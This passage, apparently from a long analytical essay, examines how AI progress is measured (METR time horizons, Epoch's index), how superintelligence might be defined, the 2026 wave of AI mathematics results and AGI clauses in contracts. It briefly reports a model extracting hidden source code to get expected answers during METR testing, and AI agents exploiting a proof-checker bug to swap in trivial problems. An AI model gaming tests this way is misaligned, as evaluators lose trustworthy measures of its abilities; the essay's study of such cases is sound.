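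*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In November, METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the new results, models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

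When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year means that task length grows eightfold every year. The same progress is linear in points and exponential in hours, so anyone who says that AI is accelerating should specify the unit.

METR examined progress inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The estimate required an index and a baseline, but not a definition of AGI.

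### Trouble at long durations

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Its set of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that ranges this wide would prevent METR from showing that Anthropic's next model, Mythos, was better than Opus 4.6.

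In an analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) found that its time-horizon estimates depended on the method. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when METR used only private tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best guess at a task's true length, and METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest.

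Language models occasionally fail tasks that should take a person only a few minutes, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. That cannot happen when systems are compared task by task. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, so reporting both horizons is more informative than reporting either alone. Similarly, Dhar and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves of success against difficulty, because two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

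The measured speed of progress also depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. METR's harder tasks from November allow it to measure longer horizons, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test task is slow and expensive. Results for longer tasks therefore depend more on guesses about how long a person would take.

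Critics have also questioned how much attention the measure gets. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software work. METR replies that measuring 99% reliability would require far more tasks, and very short ones, where a single faulty task could distort the result. A 50% success rate is also somewhat more reliable than it sounds. On tasks of about an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them and failed every time at another third. A user who knows which tasks it always completes can depend on it for those. But Marcus is right that a 50% horizon gives no assurance about new kinds of task, which are the subject of most claims based on the graph.

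Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of human testers is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people, few limits on resources and few mistakes with serious consequences. If the testers were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would not change. If they were too slow mainly on long tasks, the horizons and the doubling time would both be wrong. His criticism therefore casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their upward trend, since no plausible error in human times could turn the rise from 30 seconds to many hours into a decline.

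### Training to the test

A model can also score well for reasons other than the ability a test is meant to measure. Developers choose training data and methods partly by their effect on benchmarks, and Epoch AI concedes that its index may overestimate models whose makers do this aggressively. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do it more. If so, the real gap between open-weight models and the leading closed models is larger than the index shows.

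Comparing scores on public and private tasks is a common way to check whether a model saw the public ones in training, but it is not always conclusive. When there are few tasks, a real strength can produce the same gap. Opus 4.6 dropped from 12 hours to 7 on private tasks, and almost all of the difference came from a handful of tasks about making programs run better, which the model was also good at elsewhere. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate.

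Some models cheat during the test itself. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it broke the rules more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
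|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures is its standard practice, and it suits a buyer who wants work done within the rules. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task within the rules. Leaving the runs out removes most of the evidence about long tasks. A single horizon for this model would combine its ability with its tendency to follow instructions, and people who care about only one of these need separate tests.

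### Checkable and open-ended work

Both the Epoch index and METR's original horizon rely on tasks that somebody can score reliably. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One explanation is the way AI is trained. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use for something like choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

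The property that makes a task good for training also makes it good for a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore overrepresent the tasks on which AI improves fastest, even when no developer has trained on the test questions. Keeping the questions secret does not reduce this bias.

METR's November update tried to reduce it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved on the design task, where Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". So models are improving at both kinds of work. It is harder to say whether the gap between the two is growing, because there is no common unit for comparing a step between two verbal grades with a doubling of hours. The new tests also include only a few tasks that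 depend on judgment.

Progress can also be measured from records of actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

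In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to argue that benchmark horizons are far too long. He estimates that AI completes real research tasks with 80% reliability only if they are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from capability indices are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

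Part of this gap comes from the people used for comparison. Naam says that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the factor were ten, the gap would be much smaller, though benchmark horizons would still be three or four times too long. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case success rates would understate their progress.

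Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than forecasts implied. A rough calculation shows how this can fit with the sharp rise in success rates. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's figures with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, but an 80% horizon that rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are only suggestive, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups, but on these numbers people who need a reliable assistant have seen much less progress than people who can accept one that succeeds half the time.

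Completing more tasks does not always lead to more useful products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The extra code may be less valuable, or review, testing and a lack of customers may limit releases. The finding fits the view of Kapoor and his co-authors, who expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

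This evidence shows that the amount of coding is a poor measure of how much useful software people get, but it doesn't show that models write bad code. Someone who defines AGI by economically valuable work has good reason to count releases or sales, while someone who defines it by ability would count tasks completed correctly. Both can assess the same models without error and report very different rates of progress.

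### How far there is to go

Measuring the speed of progress requires a unit and a fixed set of tasks, but measuring the remaining distance also requires an end point in the same unit. If AI can now complete tasks that take a person one working week, and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then tasks of a working month are less than eight months away, tasks of a working year about 20 months, and tasks as long as a 40-year career more than three years. Each of these lengths is someone's standard for a human-level worker. The dates differ by years even though the speed is the same, and they would all change if the AI had to meet a different success rate.

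*Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the heading "Time Until What?" The milestones it discusses include AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do all digital tasks. The first could arrive well before the second, so a forecast of "superintelligence" can't be judged right or wrong unless it specifies a milestone.

Genewein and colleagues do name an end point. They place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum that ends in Universal AI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on a Legg–Hutter type of measure. This is an ideal in Sen's sense, and it has the drawback he described. Knowing that such an agent would be perfect doesn't show how far GPT-5 is from it, because nobody can calculate the score and the score depends on the choice of reference machine.

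For forecasts, Genewein and colleagues use trends in computing power and linked benchmarks. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Compute has a clear unit, but how much capability each tenfold increase adds is uncertain. Ability grows by a fixed amount each year if every equal step requires ten times as much compute, but it grows tenfold each year if it is proportional to compute. The unit of ability is also a choice, so the compute trend alone can't be used to measure the distance to superintelligence.

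METR's unit can't measure abilities that no human has, because it depends on people who can do the task, or at least experts who can guess how long it would take.

Even if researchers agreed on the end point and could reliably measure the speed of progress, they could predict a date only if current methods can reach that end point. A method can keep producing improvements and still stop short of the goal, and going further may then mean switching to one that performs worse at first. For example, training language models on more and more tasks brings them closer to doing most paid jobs, but it may bring them no closer to an end point based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which counts all that practice against the system.

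## Setting the threshold for superintelligence

Estimating how far away superintelligence is requires a threshold, and "better than humans" is too vague to be one. A threshold has to specify which people the machine must beat, whether they may work together and what tools they may use. No engineer could design an airliner alone, but a company of thousands can, and the same company could do much less with slide rules than with modern software. A machine might therefore outperform every individual engineer and lose to the company, but beat the company if it had only the tools of 1950.

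Good, Bostrom and Genewein and colleagues made different choices, and Bostrom changed his between 1998 and 2014.

| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, without saying whether alone or together | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds |
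| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks and domains | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less |

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not fully support his argument that such a machine could design better machines than people can. The definition requires it to surpass any one person at designing machines, but people usually design them in teams. Bostrom noted in the 1990s that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new chip. A machine could outperform each engineer at their part of the work and still design a chip more slowly than the whole team.

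Running 400 copies of the machine might solve this, but then the definition has to specify whether the copies count as one machine. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers" but excludes companies because they are not intellects. It gives no way to tell a single intellect from a well-organised group.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three possible forms of superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

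The forms suit different tasks. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a person's would get through about 27 years of thinking in a day. Ten thousand people usually can't match that, because some parts of a job have to wait for others. If *N* workers can divide a share *p* of a job among themselves, and one of them has to do the rest step by step, they finish

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

times as fast as one worker. When they can divide 90% of the job, 10,000 workers finish it only about ten times as fast. A group does have an advantage if its members bring different knowledge and approaches, though *Superintelligence 5* points out that one fast mind could also try several approaches.

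A definition therefore needs a time limit. A speed superintelligence with the abilities of an average person could answer a year's letters in a morning, but it would beat the best physicists at physics only under a deadline so short that they could hardly start.

Bostrom thinks the differences matter less in the long run, because any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building something better. Wilks (2019) finds it odd to conclude that an intelligence that is merely very fast could create the other forms. There is reason to share his doubt, since more time doesn't always help someone who can't grasp an idea, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. In Bostrom's favor, people with ordinary brains have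 been improving computers for decades.

Whoever is right, indirect reach can't serve as the threshold. If people eventually build a superintelligence, humanity has the same indirect reach as that machine and would already qualify as superintelligent.

### A research field with the tools of 2010

Genewein and colleagues avoid this result by fixing a date. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Such a group is about as large as a specialised research field or a big corporation. The machine should also need no more than about a tenth of the time, so it would have about one year to outperform the 200,000 person-years of work done by a group of 20,000.

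The bar is high partly so that nobody has to decide where an individual ends and a collective begins. A machine that meets it surpasses people both individually and in groups. The machine may consist of millions of copies, and the human side may use a team of any size or the most gifted person alive, whichever works best for the task. Bostrom observed that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, but under these rules the community can choose its best conversationalist to speak for it.

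The date is fixed because better tools and education make people more capable. Without a fixed date, a machine could stop being superintelligent when people bought better software. In the extreme case, no machine could ever qualify, because people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues say that experts starting with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. Their claim is supported by the record of AI research, which started from that technology and had built nothing close to a superintelligence by 2020.

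Fixing the date has drawbacks. The experts of 2010 have no language models, so a machine could beat them and still do no better than today's researchers do with today's AI. Judging whether people could compete with a machine, or keep it under control, requires comparing it with people who have current tools. Some tasks, such as repairing software written in 2025, would also be unfair to the 2010 experts.

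For some problems the threshold is lower than the number of experts suggests. If a tenth of the work must proceed step by step, 20,000 experts can do in ten years only what one expert could do in about a century. Real groups may do worse. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Genewein and colleagues stipulate good coordination, so their group is an ideal that nobody can assemble. They accept that a benchmark based directly on their definition would be completely impractical.

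An alternative definition, "human obsolescence", needs no imaginary group. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. Experimenters could test this by running the system with and without helpers.

Genewein and colleagues reject this threshold for two reasons. It could be much higher, because people who work with a powerful AI may still contribute something long after the AI has surpassed them. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people would no longer be needed. Even if they could add no useful thinking, somebody would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

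The high threshold is the better reason, since a different name could prevent the misunderstanding. A system might solve 90 of 100 research problems alone, while people solve 10 without it and the two together solve 95. The system solves nine times as many problems as the people do, but it does not meet the definition because they still contribute. The definition can also be too easy to meet. A system with full marks on a test meets it because nobody can raise the score, even if the system would need a great deal of help with harder work.

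### AIXI, the theoretical limit

A definition could start from the top of the scale instead of from people. Genewein and colleagues use Universal AI, which has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, as the end point. Hutter devised its formal version, an agent called AIXI.

AIXI treats every possible computer program as a guess about how its world works. As in the Legg–Hutter score, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI discards any program that fails to predict what it observes. Before acting, it calculates the reward each plan would bring if each remaining program were correct, and chooses the plan with the highest weighted average.

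For example, suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely to be right. A red button gives 10 points if the shorter program is right and nothing if the longer one is. A blue button gives 6 points in either case. Pressing red gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, so AIXI presses red. If it gets nothing, it discards the shorter program and presses blue from then on. The full calculation also includes later rewards, so AIXI experiments when it expects to gain more from what it learns than it gives up by experimenting.

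AIXI does best on average over all computable tasks, but a specialised program can still beat it on a particular benchmark.

Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without making a prediction, and there is no general method for telling in advance which ones. Researchers can write approximations that try only short programs and stop each one after a set time. These improve with more computing power, but the simplest versions need vastly more of it for each small gain, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try. There are about 10^30 possible 100-bit programs.

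Genewein and colleagues compare this theory with thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately provide a recipe for a combustion engine. But thermodynamics gives engineers a number to aim for. An engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can convert at most 50% of the heat into work, so one that converts 40% has reached four-fifths of the limit. AIXI provides no such figure for an AI system, because nobody can calculate AIXI's score or the system's.

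AIXI is therefore a poor target. It describes an ideal learner and can suggest what to add to real ones, such as better planning, but it doesn't mark the point on the scale where superintelligence begins. Even an exact score would not show that a system surpasses people in nearly every field, because two systems with the same score below the maximum can be good at very different things.

Physical and mathematical limits are not much more useful for setting the threshold. Even a superintelligence could not send signals faster than light or play provably perfect chess, which would require an impossibly long search. But chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, so these limits don't show how far a machine can surpass people.

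### Marking answers that nobody knows

On most benchmarks, people supply the correct answers or the score to beat. Neither helps much once machines are better than the people who write the tests. Demis Hassabis has suggested asking whether an AI could come up with general relativity from only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. Examiners could check its answer against a theory it had never seen. But developers would have to train the model on nothing later than Einstein's time, and a pass would show only that it had reached the level of one great physicist.

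Tests can go further when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, each with a program that can check a proposed solution regardless of the solver's ability. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing about 223,000 pairs of rows, but it could never try all 2^446,224 possible grids.

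Proof checkers do the same for problems whose solution is an argument. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes out every step of a proof and the software checks that each one follows from earlier steps or from theorems in a shared library. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended and that the software around the checker has no loopholes. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

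Contests need no answer key either, because the opponent sets the standard. Chess programs play one another, and their results give them ratings on the same kind of scale as human players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91%. If the best human is rated 2,800, one program 3,200 and another 3,600, the stronger program's expected score against the human is 99%, even if the two never play. Ratings can keep rising past the best human's, though they become less informative if the best programs draw nearly every game. Their main weakness is that they measure only skill at the game. It is also less obvious how to design a superhuman test for cooperation than for competitive games.

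Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also set problems for one another. This works well when a problem is easier to set than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two large prime numbers and have another program find them from the result. It works less well for a problem like writing a plan for a hospital, because the system that sets the problem may be no better at judging the answer than the one that solves it.

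Experiments can settle many questions about the physical world, so they can test a system's predictions even when no expert knows the answer in advance. But experiments can be slow, and it takes many of them to separate skill from luck. If experts correctly predict 60% of results and a machine predicts 70%, a laboratory would need a few hundred experiments to show the difference reliably.

### The mathematics of 2026

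Mathematics has unsolved problems whose solutions machines can check, so it provides the clearest evidence of performance above human level. Models improved quickly. Alberto (2026) recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that at the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged the models to be at about the level of contest problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a set.

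On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) reports that each proof took about three hours of computing and that about 300 were formally verified. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had worked on it for more than 150 years. The Lean version of the proof ran to 17 million lines. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof, according to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*.

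People could accept the proof before they understood it, as a test above human level requires. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and even 76,000, while leading mathematicians were only starting to follow the argument.

A list of successes doesn't show how often a system fails. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many others it had tried. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it was given. October's results allow a better estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it solved or made progress on roughly 9%.

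djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided the problem of selective reporting by counting solutions on a list of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. In six months, 32 of them fell during the wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

An older estimate gives an idea of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half of them were still open after 100 years. If the chance of a solution stays constant, the share that people resolve in *t* years is

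1 − 2^(−*t*/100)

This predicts 21 solutions per 100 problems over the 34 years to 2025, which fits djbinder's finding. Over six months it predicts 0.35 solutions per 100 problems, so the pace in 2026 was about 90 times as fast as predicted. The comparison is rough, because the lists differ and people remember some conjectures only because they stayed open for so long.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. A different ranking would probably give a number other than 32, but it could hardly account for such a large jump.

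Two findings count against the suspicion that AI has solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. First, AI does not seem to rely more than humans do on finding counterexamples, which can require only one lucky discovery. djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Second, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, as Mowshowitz points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

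AI therefore surpasses any individual mathematician at solving open problems, which is Good's comparison applied to a single activity. It is harder to say whether AI meets DeepMind's bar, because mathematicians have never put tens of thousands of people on one problem for ten years. Matt Zaremsky's group had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, making about one breakthrough a year, when OpenAI's results arrived. By the formula above, the whole profession resolves about 7% of notable conjectures in a decade. OpenAI's model made progress on 9% of its problems at about three hours per proof, though many of those problems may have been easier and some of the solutions were partial. AI clearly meets the speed requirement, but nobody knows how much more a coordinated profession would have solved.

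The Riemann proof would not satisfy the human obsolescence definition. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If his guidance was necessary, Claude with a person was still better than Claude alone.

### From mathematics to other fields

Genewein and colleagues do not count a system that is superhuman in only one domain, such as AlphaGo, as a superintelligence. Solving open problems is only part of one domain, mathematics. According to Defector's article, mathematicians develop "taste" while they struggle with old conjectures, and use it to propose new ones. djbinder's count does not measure whether AI can propose questions worth decades of work.

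Genewein and colleagues raise a related doubt about creativity. They suggest that AI's discoveries so far, including new theorems, mostly combine familiar ideas or explore existing frameworks, and that a superintelligence may need to create new frameworks, as Einstein did. This requirement would be demanding, because most scientists never create a new framework. It would also be hard to test, since people may take decades to recognise that an idea has changed a field.

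Outside mathematics, AI has made the most similar progress in theoretical computer science, where researchers also settle questions by proof. Results in physics are mixed. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, or chunks of text, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed at this for decades, so the attempt doesn't show that AI is below human level. It does show that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to physics, where only experiments can decide between mathematically sound theories.

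Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, AI could become extremely powerful before it met any definition of superintelligence in the table, because all of them also cover work that is hard to test.

Bostrom's 1998 definition explicitly includes wisdom and social skills. Testers could compare negotiators by the deals they reach, or advisers by how their clients fare ten years later, but luck would affect the results, and some results would arrive long after the system was obsolete. Good's definition makes no exception for such skills, but Bostrom's later wording would let somebody exclude them.

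## Fitting the definition to its use in research, contracts and law

Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence helps researchers think about where progress could lead, but no court could apply it, because nobody could assemble tens of thousands of experts and deny them everything invented since 2010. A judge could easily apply a rule based on how much money a system has earned, but researchers couldn't use that rule to decide what to build. Researchers can work with a vague goal if it points them in a useful direction. The parties to a contract need an event that both will recognise, even when one of them loses money by it. Developers need to be able to tell in advance what a criminal law prohibits.

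### Replacing AGI as a research goal

In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Like Geoffrey Irving, who compared the pursuit of AGI to a drive towards the Alps, she thinks a vague word was good enough while AGI was far off. The best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Their abilities are so uneven that they may meet different definitions at very different times.

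Toner advises people to name the change they expect and what would cause it. For someone who expects AI to improve itself faster and faster, the milestone is AI research that runs without people. For someone who expects permanent mass unemployment, it is AI as adaptable as a human worker. An AI that could do without people would need to secure its own energy and chips, and a conscious AI would change how people ought to treat it. A system could reach one of these milestones without the rest, for example by automating AI research while being unable to keep a power station running.

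Even specific milestones can be disputed. For example, it is unclear whether research is fully automated if a person approves the budget but does nothing else. Toner also quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra warning that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" in very different ways. She therefore suggests describing vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such growth would be unmistakable, but it would come far too late to help a laboratory decide what to work on.

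Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system would have it if it could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and could also do things that people can't. They think a useful goal must be achievable in theory, as general as it claims to be, and defined so that researchers can measure progress. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable for any finite system. They call Chollet's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent for treating human ability as general. They think the definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't let researchers measure progress, because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

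The complaint about consistency is weak. Physicists still use the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "indivisible", and the name did not prevent them from learning to split atoms. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a word's meaning matters when a whole field takes its goal from it, since people who believe that humans are fully general may settle for imitating them. This is a fair criticism of Turing's game. But a laboratory could use Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities to find its model's weaknesses whatever the list is called.

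Their complaint about measurement is more serious, and it also applies to their own proposal to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. Suppose one system learns a new programming language in an hour and a country's tax law in a month, while another takes a month to learn the language and an hour to learn the law. Someone has to weight the two tasks to decide which system is more adaptable. They also have to list the "important" tasks and set a time limit, because a system that needs a thousand years to learn plumbing has not usefully adapted.

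Unlike most definitions of AGI, the proposal addresses methods. Goldfeder and colleagues think it favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. A laboratory could accept the goal but pursue it with different methods.

In a 2025 position paper, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues went further and urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They warned that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus and makes value judgments look like technical ones. They wanted researchers to pursue many specific goals at once and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

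A vague shared aim can be useful. "Curing cancer" covers many different diseases, yet it has attracted money and talent and given researchers a reason to read one another's work. The term "AGI" similarly brought together people who disagreed about methods but were dissatisfied with narrow programs. To run a clinical trial, though, cancer researchers have to specify a disease, a treatment and an outcome. A vague aim can help people choose a field, but they need a more specific one to judge whether a project has succeeded.

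Toner thinks "superintelligence" can still serve as a rough direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago, because it is further from today's systems. One of her readers objected that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing.

### Intelligence as a term of praise

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that "intelligent" works much like "courageous", a word that both describes what someone did and praises them for it. On his account, to call a system intelligent is to judge how well it handles particular situations, not to report a quantity that it carries from one situation to the next.

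If he is right, choosing which tasks count is partly an ethical choice. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, so a machine may get credit for writing advertisements but not for keeping a lonely neighbour company, unless somebody pays for it. Whoever applies Goldfeder and colleagues' word "important" has to make the same choice. But once someone has fixed the tasks and the pass mark, whether a machine passes is a question of fact. People who would have chosen other tasks can accept the result and still refuse to call it "intelligence".

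Klotz also doubts that general intelligence is as valuable as people assume. He points out that people rank species by technology and culture, which are products of general intelligence. He proposes ranking them by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and have never invented anything that could wipe them out. Klotz thinks that even an AGI with the right goals would inherit the danger of inventing such a thing, so anyone who builds one has a duty of caution.

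The comparison is lopsided because horseshoe crabs are a group of species, whereas *Homo sapiens* is only one. The oldest lineages are also the rare survivors among a huge number of unintelligent ones that died out. Klotz himself cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains are less likely to die in the wild, and humans are the only species that might deflect an asteroid. There is just one example of general intelligence, and it is young, so its long-term record is unknown, which is all Klotz claims. This is still a reason for researchers to say what they want an AGI for, because "more intelligence" isn't obviously good in itself.

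*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that the term AGI mainly benefits the people who promote it. Each organisation defines it to suit its own finances, the paper argues, and promises of AGI help companies attract public money and avoid regulation. Its examples include Stargate, a huge investment programme for AI infrastructure, and a 2025 vote in the US House of Representatives to block state AI laws for ten years.

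A term can benefit the people who promote it and still refer to something real, so this argument doesn't show that AGI is a myth. Hanna and Bender also described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words. That description is hard to defend now that language models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Their point about money is much stronger, and the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is a good example.

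### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in return for a licence that covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, using the definition in the company's charter. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" is vague enough that the two companies could have disagreed at length about whether a system met it.

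According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between the companies contained a more exact test: whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. The figure makes commercial sense because an investor wants access to a technology at least until the investment has paid off. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because profit also depends on competition. If two companies own equally capable systems, one with no competitors might earn $20 billion a year and reach the target in five years, while one that has to cut its prices might earn $2 billion a year and need fifty. If the test is instead what a system *could* earn, the companies have to agree on a forecast, which removes the certainty that made a profit figure attractive.

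In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the consequences of such a declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even for models developed after AGI. But it could lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods sooner if the panel confirmed AGI.

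A panel is less likely than OpenAI's board to favour one side, but it still needs a definition. An expert who agrees with Chollet would ask how efficiently the system learns, while one who agrees with the charter would ask which jobs it can do. These experts could study the same model, make no mistakes and still vote differently, so the result might depend on who chose the panel.

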